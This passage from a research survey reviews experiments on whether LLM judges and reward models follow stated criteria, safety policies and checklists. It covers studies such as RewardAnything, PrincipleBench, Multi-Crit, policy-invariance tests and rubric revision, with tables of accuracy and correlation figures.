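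The table shows how often prompted judges picked the response that the criteria favoured. The first two columns of figures cover 980 pairs on one set of topics, and the last two cover 793 pairs selected by type of criterion. Qwen3 is a family of open models, here with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

| Judge | 980 pairs: user's choice favoured | 980 pairs: rejected response favoured | 793 pairs: user's choice favoured | 793 pairs: rejected response favoured |
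|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 64.3% | 54.7% | 57.3% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 73.7% | 64.3% | 78.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86.2% | 78.6% | 86.6% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 88.1% | 82.6% | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 86.2% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 90.3% | 85.2% | 91.1% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 88.2% |

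Every judge except the smallest model could usually follow criteria favouring either response. Without any criteria, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 picked the response the user had rejected in 40.5% of the 980 pairs. Criteria that favoured that response raised the figure to 78.6%, and criteria that favoured the user's choice lowered it to 13.8%. Switching between the two sets of criteria must therefore have changed the model's choice on at least 64.8% of the pairs.

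A judge with no preference of its own should be equally accurate whether the criteria favour the chosen or the rejected response. All eight judges were less accurate when the criteria favoured the rejected response, by between 5 and 18 percentage points. Larger Qwen3 models were generally more accurate but still had this gap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the widest. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to training that gave the judges the average preferences of the crowd.

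A further result makes it less likely that the gap arose because GPT-4o wrote vaguer criteria for weaker responses. When Jia and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on similar criteria, its accuracy on the 980 pairs rose to 97.0% in one direction and 97.5% in the other. The criteria therefore contained enough information to identify the intended response in nearly every pair, although the trained model may also have learned some of GPT-4o's habits in writing them.

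These scores probably overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both responses. A developer has to write a prompt before seeing the responses, so its criteria will seldom distinguish them as clearly. Jia and colleagues approximated this by altering the criteria that favoured the rejected response. On the 980 pairs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 83.5% when they cut the average number of criteria from 4.5 to 1.9, and to 82.2% when they added irrelevant ones. It fell to 72.1% when they replaced some of the criteria with others that favoured the opposite response. Most of the criteria still favoured the intended response, but the researchers counted each as equally important, so a judge that gave one opposing criterion more weight would be marked wrong even if it had understood them all.

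Changing the criterion can reorder a whole ranking. Jia and colleagues used their trained model to judge 12 chatbots. DeepSeek-R1 came first when the criterion was in-depth analysis and last when it was concise, readable answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from last to first.

### Ranking responses under a stated principle

*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward model that takes a principle as input along with the responses it scores, and a benchmark, RABench, for testing such models. The researchers wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set aside 50 for the benchmark. One of the 200 favours "clear, concise language without any jargons". For each combination of principle and request, ten language models wrote responses intended to follow the principle.

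To produce the reference rankings, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then each scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm extracted the longest ordering in which enough of the four models, for example three, supported every pairwise comparison. The researchers kept a ranking only if two people checked it and both considered it valid. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

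| Model tested | Role in the reference rankings | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Helped make them | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything, 8 billion | Learned from rankings made the same way | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Helped make them | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Helped make them | 72.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | None | 71.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | None | 71.3% |
| GRM-Llama3.2, 3 billion | None | 64.8% |
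| GPT-4.1 Nano | None | 64.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | None | 63.0% |

Each of the top three models had either helped make the reference rankings or learned from rankings by the same four judges, though RewardAnything's training used different principles and requests. The human check removed rankings that looked wrong, but people shown a plausible ranking may accept it even if they would have ranked the responses differently themselves.

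A high score is also possible without much attention to the principle. FsfairX-LLaMA3, a conventional reward model trained to score general quality, did as well as the general-purpose Qwen3. A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles still ordered 67.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 81.9% for the full version. More than half of the full model's advantage over guessing therefore remained without any stated criterion. This is plausible because a more capable model will often write a response that is both better in general and closer to the principle. RABench also has new responses for each principle, so it doesn't show whether a judge would reverse its choice between the same two responses when the principle changed.

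A smaller experiment in the same paper does hold the responses fixed and varies only the principle given to RewardAnything. Yu and colleagues used the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark, where a short correct answer is often paired with a long, well-formatted wrong one. RewardAnything chose correctly 82.5% of the time when told to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when told to consider length only if the answers were equally correct. Its accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance.

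The bare list "accurate and detailed" did worse than the vague instruction "Good responses are preferred". Yu and colleagues suggest that naming several aims without saying how to combine them creates ambiguity. Detail favours the wrong answer in these pairs, so a simpler possibility is that naming it increased its weight. The best results in this comparison came from a principle that ranked the criteria and specified that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one.

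### Human labels for named faults

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from NVIDIA, introduces PrincipleBench, a benchmark whose reference labels come from people. In an earlier project, three annotators had marked whether each response had particular faults, such as incorrect information, repetition or missing key information. Wang and colleagues reworded seven of these faults as positive principles, including "accuracy of facts" and "avoidance of repetition". They kept a pair of responses only if all three annotators agreed that one satisfied the principle and the other did not, which left 487 samples.

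The main model reads one response and one principle and predicts "Yes" or "No". The score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and the response with the higher score wins. Since the model never sees the responses together, their order can't affect the scores. Judges that compare two responses directly had to choose correctly in both orders, which a judge guessing at random would do a quarter of the time. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of mostly factual and logical correctness, RewardAnything scored 77.1% with the correct response first, 65.1% with it second, and 62.6% when it had to be right in both orders.

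On PrincipleBench, the main model scored 91.6% and RewardAnything scored 73.5%. But a reward model that Wang and colleagues had trained on the same requests and responses, without any principles, scored 89.5%. With the principle, the main model judged about ten more of the 487 samples correctly. The response with the named fault was usually worse overall, so a judge could do well even if it ignored the criterion. The gains were largest for criteria that general quality predicts less well. On repetition, the main model scored 100% and the model without principles scored 89.7%, while on accuracy the main model was slightly behind, with 89.4% compared with 91.5%.

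A version that wrote out its reasoning before answering also judged responses one at a time, but scored only 83.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models, whose training rewards correct answers, give correctness too much weight even when the principle is about something else. If they are right, training can give a model a default criterion as well as a default preference between responses.

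Wang and colleagues also changed the principle while keeping the model fixed. On JudgeBench, they had used a different principle for each kind of question, and overall accuracy was 76.3%. It fell to 70.9% when they used "accuracy of information" for every question. For logical reasoning questions, the original principle was "ethical compliance", which is not an obvious choice, yet replacing it with "accuracy of information" lowered the score from 74.5% to 69.4%. For knowledge questions, the original principle was "accuracy", and the same replacement lowered the score from 74.0% to 70.1%. JudgeBench is about as small as PrincipleBench, so differences of this size in one category depend on few questions. Still, these results give reason to doubt that the principle whose name best describes the task always produces the best labels.

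### Opposite human verdicts on the same pair

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of responses to questions about images, with human labels that include real conflicts between criteria. Nine doctoral students compared the responses on one criterion at a time, with three students for each pair. The researchers kept a label if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. For open-ended questions, the criteria were completeness, visual grounding (use of details in the image), freedom from factual errors, expressiveness and clarity. Questions with a checkable answer had a similar list that included exploration of alternatives and efficiency. The final set has 425 questions and 1,425 labels, with 782 cases in which two criteria favour different responses.

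The researchers deliberately selected hard pairs. They removed most pairs with very different lengths, and for checkable questions they kept only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. They also discarded any pair on which three strong models agreed about which response was better overall. The scores therefore reflect judges' performance on close decisions and would probably be higher on ordinary data.

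Xiong and colleagues gave each judge one criterion per call and told it to ignore all others. They count how often a judge gives different answers when two criteria conflict, how often it gets both sides of a conflict right, and how often it is right on every criterion for a question. Suppose people prefer response A for completeness and B for freedom from errors. A judge that picks A both times fails all three measures, while one that picks B for completeness and A for freedom from errors passes only the first.

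| Judge | Question type | All criteria right | Conflict resolved | Trade-off noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Open-ended | 32.8% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | Open-ended | 31.4% | 44.9% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | Open-ended | 29.8% | 38.5% | 62.6% |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | Open-ended | 30.4% | 33.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Open-ended | 9.4% | 17.3% | 36.1% |
| o4-mini | Checkable | 53.2% | 65.8% | 83.5% |
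| GPT-4o | Checkable | 41.3% | 55.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5 | Checkable | 45.2% | 56.6% | 78.9% |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | Checkable | 37.3% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | Checkable | 16.7% | 25.6% | 66.1% |

On open-ended questions, all 25 judges noticed trade-offs less often than expected from random choice. A judge that chose at random on each criterion would give mixed answers 75% of the time on a question with three criteria, and these questions have 3.3 on average. The best result was 66.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges tended to favour the same response on different criteria, even though each answer came from a separate call and people had found a conflict. A general preference for one response would produce this pattern. But the stronger judges resolved considerably more conflicts correctly than the 25% expected by chance, so the named criterion did influence their choices.

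Training a judge on overall preferences can strengthen its general preference. UnifiedReward, a judge built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, detected 16.5% of open-ended trade-offs and resolved 8.4% of conflicts, about half the rates of its base model. R1-Reward, another judge with the same base, improved on both measures for open-ended questions but did slightly worse on both for checkable ones. The study dates from 2025, and newer judges may separate the criteria better.

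### When models write the criteria and the answers

Models wrote the criteria or supplied the reference answers in three of these five experiments:

| Experiment | Who wrote the criteria | Who decided the correct answer | Opposing criteria for the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues, reversed labels | A model, from labelled pairs | People, with the labels then reversed | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | GPT-4o, after reading each pair | GPT-4o | Yes |
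| RABench | Researchers | Four models, with a human check | No |
| PrincipleBench | Researchers, from earlier annotation questions | People | Not by design |
| Multi-Crit | Researchers | People | Yes |

When a model decides the correct answer, a judge scores well if it interprets the criterion as that model does. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' interpretations differ. They had several models propose principles, as in Inverse Constitutional AI, then took a sample from each model and had every model apply all the sampled principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency that also occurs within a single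 model, but some comes from models interpreting the same words differently.

Even with agreement on each principle, there are different ways to combine them. Clifford and colleagues compared a judge that saw the whole list and gave one verdict with a majority vote over separate judgements on each principle. The two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The judge matched 64.5% of the human labels and the majority vote 60.7%, so the judge's unstated weighting of the principles was somewhat closer to people's than equal weighting was.

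The researchers then discarded weak principles early and rewrote borderline ones, using examples where each had succeeded or failed. Agreement between the judge and the majority vote rose from 73% to 78%, although the margins of error overlap. The accuracy of the judge, which weighs the principles privately, hardly changed, reaching 65.5%. The accuracy of the majority vote, which anyone can check, rose to almost the same level, 64.6%.

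## Experiments that change how a criterion is described

Models can interpret the same principle differently, as Clifford and colleagues found, so developers often add a description to specify what it means. But a judge model already associates some meaning with words such as "coherent" or "safe". A description that matches this meaning adds little to the name, and the model may not follow one that differs from it.

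### From a bare name to a full description

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave judges prompts with increasing detail about what to score. The shortest prompt asked only for a score from 1 to 5 for the quality of a response. A longer one also named a criterion, such as "logicality". The longest also defined the criterion and described what deserved each score. For logicality, a story full of absurdities earned 1 and one that fully obeyed common sense earned 5.

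The researchers also tried a measure that needs no evaluation prompt. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, calculated from the probability the model gives to each successive token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | task and earlier tokens))

Fluent, conventional text tends to have low perplexity. If perplexity matches human ratings as well as a judge's scores do, the judge may be rewarding familiar-looking text instead of applying the instructions.

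The table gives the average correlation with human ratings, across 34 criteria from eight datasets.

| Model | Perplexity | "Quality" only | Criterion named | Criterion fully described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | not measured | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not measured | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
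| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, adding the criterion's name to the prompt raised the correlation by 0.054, and adding its description raised it by a further 0.001. The description helped the two smallest models more and made Phi-3 worse. It also helped more with unusual tasks. On two collections of stories, with criteria such as surprise and empathy, the average correlation across models rose from 0.273 to 0.340 and from 0.262 to 0.318. On step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 0.349 to 0.392. For fluency, where the name is probably clear enough, the description made almost no difference (0.314 and 0.312), and perplexity had a higher correlation than either prompt, at 0.430.

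Describing a criterion also can't give a judge model an ability it lacks. On logical correctness, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for the larger Llama 3. GPT-4 was the only model to give low scores to illogical answers.

All these models are now old, and the gains may differ in size for current ones. The descriptions came from the guidelines for the human raters and mostly gave the criteria their ordinary meanings. If such a description changes nothing, even with a newer model, the judge may have ignored it or may already have been applying that meaning. To find out which, a researcher would have to describe the criterion in a way the judge would not expect.

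If a judge follows the description of a criterion, its judgement should change when the description's meaning changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. An experiment has to check both, because a judge that ignores the description will also be unaffected by rewording, and one that reacts to every edit will also react to changes in meaning.

### Giving "safe" a different meaning

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tests whether LLM judges adapt when the meaning of "safe" changes. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three specialised safety classifiers, judged whether requests to a chatbot were safe. The standard policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. For most of these topics, neutral information counted as safe and only more serious content counted as unsafe. Human annotators had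 recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could determine the correct answer under a different policy without new labels.

They began by removing the definition. Average accuracy stayed within about 0.02 of its earlier value, which suggests that the policy was close to what the judges already meant by "safe". They then tried two definitions that were not:

- Under variant A, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe.
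- Under variant B, any mention of a listed topic was unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services.

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although following the new definitions would have required them to change more than 15%.

The judges could follow an odd definition when it didn't compete with their usual one. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges correctly classified over 95% of a set of texts about sports and other topics. Most also applied this rule to the multilingual requests, marking harmful ones as safe because they did not mention a ball sport. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, still got between 15% and 45% of these requests wrong.

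The researchers also removed the idea of safety from the prompt by having the judges sort requests into "1" and "2", with the same topics and rules. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to variants A and B. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose from 57.5% to 68.1% on the multilingual requests under variant A.

The neutral labels raised balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across datasets and variants, and lowered it in the other two. In one of those two, where the judges also saw the chatbots' responses, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, about the level of guessing. The experiment supports the idea that familiar labels pull judges towards familiar meanings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the word "safe", because the neutral prompt also set out a separate rule for each topic and category.

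### Rewording a policy without changing it

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements on records of AI agents' actions. The judge decided whether an agent had broken a safety policy, for example by helping with fraud or sharing data without permission. The test has three principles:

- **Equivalent wording:** rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.
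- **A changed threshold:** making the policy more lenient should change verdicts from unsafe to safe, and seldom the other way.
- **Ambiguity:** verdicts that do change under equivalent wording should be concentrated in cases that people also find debatable.

For the equivalent rewrites, the researchers changed sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions. For example, one original clause forbids an agent to share private information without verified authorisation. A rewrite puts the exception first, allowing sharing with authorisation and then calling sharing without it a violation. Three people checked each rewrite on six points, including scope, exceptions and the default verdict when evidence was unclear. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three agreed that all six were unchanged.

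Judges sometimes disagree with themselves on an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore subtracted this noise:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts changed by the rewrite − share changed by rerunning the same prompt

If a rewrite changes 8% of verdicts and a rerun changes 7%, the excess is one percentage point. The excess is negative when the rewrite happens to change fewer verdicts than the reruns. In the table, the three columns for equivalent rewrites give the excess, and the last column gives all changes.

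| Judge | Identical rerun | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict policy replaced by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

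Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges react about as strongly to meaningless edits as to meaningful ones. Replacing the strict policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction, while the largest excess from an equivalent rewrite was 10.4%. The smaller effect still matters because a developer could change several verdicts in a hundred just by tidying the prompt.

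On the third principle, between 18% and 43% of the four smaller judges' verdict changes came from equivalent rewrites in clear cases, where human labels under a strict and a lenient standard agreed. The share was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge tested. These shares include changes that would have occurred on a rerun with the same wording. Since the rewrites changed no more of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts than reruns did, its 31% is weak evidence of a wording problem. For the four smaller judges, the excess over reruns on clear cases alone was between 2.7% and 6.5%, which is better evidence that ambiguity doesn't explain the whole effect.

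Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) point out in *JudgeSense* that subtracting noise can make a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement left to lose. They therefore don't interpret the difference when a judge agrees with itself on fewer than 90% of items. All five judges above meet that threshold.

Their own study covers 25 judges and includes 130 pairs in which the judge picks the better response. Rewording the instruction reduced agreement on this task and three others by more than reruns alone did. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, where it was about three times the next largest. It was still the largest after the researchers reduced the five scores to two categories. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) converts the criteria into a fixed scoring specification and adjusts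 the scores afterwards, which kept agreement with human scores relatively stable when the criteria were reworded or reordered.

The response to Weng and colleagues' lenient policy was much larger than the 5% response in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, perhaps because the two experiments changed different things. Weng and colleagues' strict policy told judges to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and their lenient policy told them to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. Judges may follow an instruction about doubtful cases more readily than one that reclassifies a topic they have learned to treat as safe or unsafe. The agent records also included many disputed cases by design. Weng and colleagues measured the direction of the changes but not whether each new verdict was correct, so some judges may have changed too many verdicts.

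### Replacing the description with a checklist

A developer can also break a description into yes-or-no questions. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that the content of such questions mattered far more than the choice of judge.

Their main test used reports by an AI agent that looks for security weaknesses in a company's cloud systems. The researchers invented 12 systems and wrote two correct and four flawed reports for each. A flawed report missed a weakness, invented one, placed it on the wrong resource or exaggerated its impact. The judge saw the report, a checklist and the facts about the system. A report passed only if every answer on the checklist was "Yes".

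A six-item checklist written by a researcher passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while a twelve-item checklist written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 4.2%. Both caught every flawed report. The choice of judge made little difference. Across Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the pass rate for correct reports ranged only from 95.8% to 100% with the researcher's checklist and from 0% to 4.2% with the model's.

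The model's checklist was stricter because it required things that were not part of the task. For a storage system with exposed payroll files, it required a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The correct reports identified the exposure but gave no advice, so they failed.

With less specific instructions, the choice of judge mattered more. Under one prompt, judges rated groundedness, completeness and actionability from 1 to 5, and a report passed only with top scores. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. Under another prompt, which didn't mention completeness, judges gave only an overall pass or fail. All three passed every correct report, but they also passed 75% to 100% of reports that had missed a weakness.

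These results are pass rates, and the same checklist could affect preference labels differently. If two correct reports both fail, comparing them by pass or fail gives a tie. A pipeline that counts "Yes" answers would produce a preference, but with the model's checklist it would favour the report with unrequested advice.

### Why requiring every check is strict

A correct response passes an all-must-pass checklist only if the judge makes no mistake on any check. If the mistakes are independent and p_i is the share of correct responses that pass check i, then

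P(correct response passes) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k

If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct responses, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of correct responses (0.95^10) pass all ten. With twenty checks, about 36% pass. Someone reviewing the list one check at a time may not notice the problem, because each check looks reasonable on its own.

The exact figure depends on whether the checks fail independently. If ten checks each fail 5% of responses, 95% of responses pass all ten when every check fails the same ones, and 50% do when no two checks fail the same response. In Asgari and colleagues' security test, multiplying the pass rates within each system predicted the overall pass rate to within two percentage points.

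A longer checklist can catch more flawed work without rejecting more correct work. As the researcher's list grew from two checks to six, the share of flawed reports it caught rose from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports it passed stayed at 95.8% because those reports also satisfied the added checks.

General checks did more harm on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported statements in responses based on source texts. With no checklist, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the responses that people considered faithful and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten model-written checks, it passed only 41.2% of the faithful responses and caught 95.0% of the unfaithful ones. One check prohibited inferences beyond what the source directly supported. More than half of the faithful answers to questions failed this check, because combining several passages often requires a small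 inference that the annotators had accepted.

When the researchers presented the same ten checks as one paragraph and asked for a single verdict, 75.0% of faithful responses passed. A judge giving one verdict can overlook a borderline fault that would fail a response under an all-must-pass rule. In the security test, this change of format made almost no difference, but relaxing the rule to allow one "No" on another model-written checklist also raised the share of correct reports that passed, from 5.6% to 69.4%.

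### When a model revises the standard

Developers often have a model look for gaps and ambiguities in a checklist. Asgari and colleagues started with the researcher's checks and had a model revise them this way for four rounds. With Opus revising, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. It fell to 5.6% with Haiku and 63.9% with Sonnet. Most of the new requirements concerned advice on fixing the weaknesses, which the task had not required.

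Revision could also make a checklist too lenient. In another test, Opus first corrected a model-written checklist using 36 reports labelled as passing or failing. It made advice optional and added an open question about whether the report covered every other real weakness. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to more than 80%. Opus then reviewed the improved checklist without labels and deleted the open question for nearly every system, calling it "vague" in one note. Before this review, the checklist caught every report that omitted an unexpected weakness, but after four rounds of review it caught only 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in another.

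To find out which checks the revisions had removed, the researchers divided responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that failed it, so if two checks failed a report, each received half. This is the Shapley value, a standard way to share credit among contributors. If the checks are added to an empty list in random order, the report fails when the first of those two is added, and each is equally likely to be first. A check's share counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct.

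The models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had been the only check to catch some flawed report, and only two had been blamed for any harm. The revisions therefore removed many useful checks but almost none of the harmful ones.

Testing the checklist on examples written by the same model didn't reveal the problem, because the model had written its good reports to its own standard, with advice included. The judge's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72 invented reports in every round, while 94% of the correct real reports still failed. A more successful safeguard used labelled reports to block harmful edits and protected checks that had come from people or labels. It kept nine of ten revision sequences within five points of their starting quality.

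On RAGTruth, revision also moved the standard away from human labels. After a correction based on those labels, 71.4% of faithful responses passed. One round of review without labels lowered this to 46.4%, partly because the model became strict again about minor details, on which the labels had made it more lenient.

### Concrete questions and familiar words

Judges largely kept their own meaning of "safe" but applied the security checklists almost identically. One interpretation is that a concrete yes-or-no question leaves less room for a model's own idea of a word. For example, a judge can tell whether a report mentions disabled logging mostly by reading it. The results for neutral labels and for the 1-to-5 ratings fit this interpretation, although none of the studies tested it directly.

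Concreteness may not be why the security checks were easy to follow, since judges resisted "Any mention of sexual content is unsafe", which is also quite concrete. The checks may have been easy to follow because they did not conflict with anything the judges had learned in safety training. All three judges in that study were Claude models, so their close agreement may partly reflect similar training.

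*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI judge reverses its verdict when the criteria are reversed. The study used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with its own checks written by clinicians. A model rewrote the checks to reverse their meaning, while the chatbots' responses stayed the same. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses from one chatbot and 32.2% from another.

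The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might do much better. Some reversals may also have been imperfect. If "recommends a scan" became "advises against a scan", a response that didn't mention scans would correctly fail both. The researchers inspected the rewritten checks, but a true negation, such as "does not recommend a scan", would be a cleaner test. Even so, the low rates show that not every judge follows a criterion just because it is specific.

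A better test would vary concreteness and conflict separately, with the same judges and responses. Each standard would appear once as a definition of a broad word and once as yes-or-no questions, with a fixed rule turning the answers into a verdict. Some standards would agree with the judges' usual views and others would contradict them. If concreteness matters, the questions should help most with the standards that contradict those views. If judges answer wrongly even when asked whether a request mentions sex, the conflict is the more likely cause of their errors.

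*RubricRAG* (2026) uses part of this design. Its judges evaluate good and bad responses with no criteria, with five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 narrower criteria shared across requests, and with checks written for each request. It would test the interpretation if it also included standards that contradict the judges' usual views and used judges from several model families.

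## Whether judges keep the criteria apart

Naming five criteria in a prompt is most useful if the judge assesses five different things. If it treats "accurate", "clear" and "complete" as three ways of asking whether a response is good, listing all three adds little, and the average of the three scores still reflects one overall impression. In psychological testing, measures of different things have discriminant validity when their scores aren't too closely related, so scores on an arithmetic test shouldn't simply rise and fall with scores on a vocabulary test. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question whether LLM judges have this property, since a score for one criterion may partly reflect another.

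To test whether a judge keeps criteria apart, some studies correlate its scores on different criteria across many texts. Others alter one quality of a text and record which scores change.

### Why correlated scores don't prove confusion

Even a perfect judge's scores for fluency and informativeness would be correlated, because a capable writer or model tends to produce text that is both fluent and informative. A correlation of 0.6 across a thousand summaries would therefore not by itself show that a judge is confusing the two.

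Human ratings of different qualities also correlate with one another, which complicates the usual way of validating a judge. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that a metric can therefore correlate well with human ratings of a quality it doesn't measure. The same caution applies to Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark on which scores for different criteria nearly collapse into one factor, as the next section describes.

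Comparing the judge with people who rated the same texts helps, because the texts' real qualities are the same for both. Noise can still distort the comparison. If a score's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't noise, and the noise in the two scores is unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

If the true correlation between two criteria is 0.6, a judge with almost no noise in its scores shows a correlation of about 0.6. A person whose scores on each criterion have a reliability of 0.5 shows a correlation of only 0.3. The noise makes the person appear to separate the criteria better than the judge does, even though they don't.

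Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) first made a comparison of this kind in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, using GPT-3.5 to score texts from SummEval, a collection of news summaries rated by people for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For most pairs of criteria, the model's scores correlated much more strongly than the human ratings did. Its scores for one criterion also sometimes matched human ratings of another criterion better than human ratings of the same one. These results suggest that the model confuses the criteria, but differences in noise may account for part of the gap. Their main experiment avoids this problem by altering the texts.

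### Altering one quality of a text

Hu and colleagues read about 300 papers to write clear definitions of 11 common criteria, which they arranged in a tree. Readability covers fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency includes grammaticality. Faithfulness covers non-contradiction (nothing conflicts with the source) and non-hallucination (nothing goes beyond it). The remaining criteria are informativeness, adequacy and overall quality. When a text is altered to make it worse on one criterion, its score should fall for that criterion and for any broader criterion that includes it, while its other scores stay the same.

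The researchers designed 18 alterations, such as misspelling words, deleting a sentence, swapping sentences, adding invented details or contradicting the source. GPT-4 applied each one to 1,000 texts, including summaries, paraphrases and prose descriptions of tables. For a sample, 40 human annotators judged which criteria each alteration affected, with four judgements per item. With the most detailed definitions, the annotators' judgements matched the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

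The judge then scored the original and altered texts on each criterion. The effect of an alteration on a criterion is the average fall in score:

effect = (1/N) Σ [score of original text − score of altered text]

In one summary, Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian considers other brands better than Apple, and Josh will call Brian after work. The misspelled version contains "wantts" and "kno" but keeps every fact. Its scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality should fall, but its informativeness score should stay the same.

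GPT-3.5's fluency scores fell by an average of 3.27 points on a five-point scale across all the misspelled texts, while its informativeness scores fell by 0.61 points, about a fifth as much. The table shows these results alongside those for four other alterations, all using the detailed definitions.

| Alteration | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
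| Misspelled words | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Invented details added | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Contradictions had the largest effect on scores for other criteria. They lowered the fluency score three quarters as much as they lowered the non-contradiction score, although a false sentence can be fluent. The effect of invented details was more confined to the relevant criterion, so the judge didn't treat all the criteria as the same.

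The tendency of good texts to be good in several ways could explain correlated scores, but it can't explain why both scores fell here, because the two versions of a text differ only in the alteration. An alteration could have damaged two qualities at once, but the annotators had consistently judged that misspellings don't affect informativeness and that contradictions don't affect fluency.

The last two rows of the table show a different failure. GPT-3.5 barely changed any score, although deleting a sentence should lower informativeness and swapping sentences should lower coherence. If a judge misses an alteration, its scores on the other criteria won't change either, so a test of whether it keeps the criteria apart must also check that the intended score changes.

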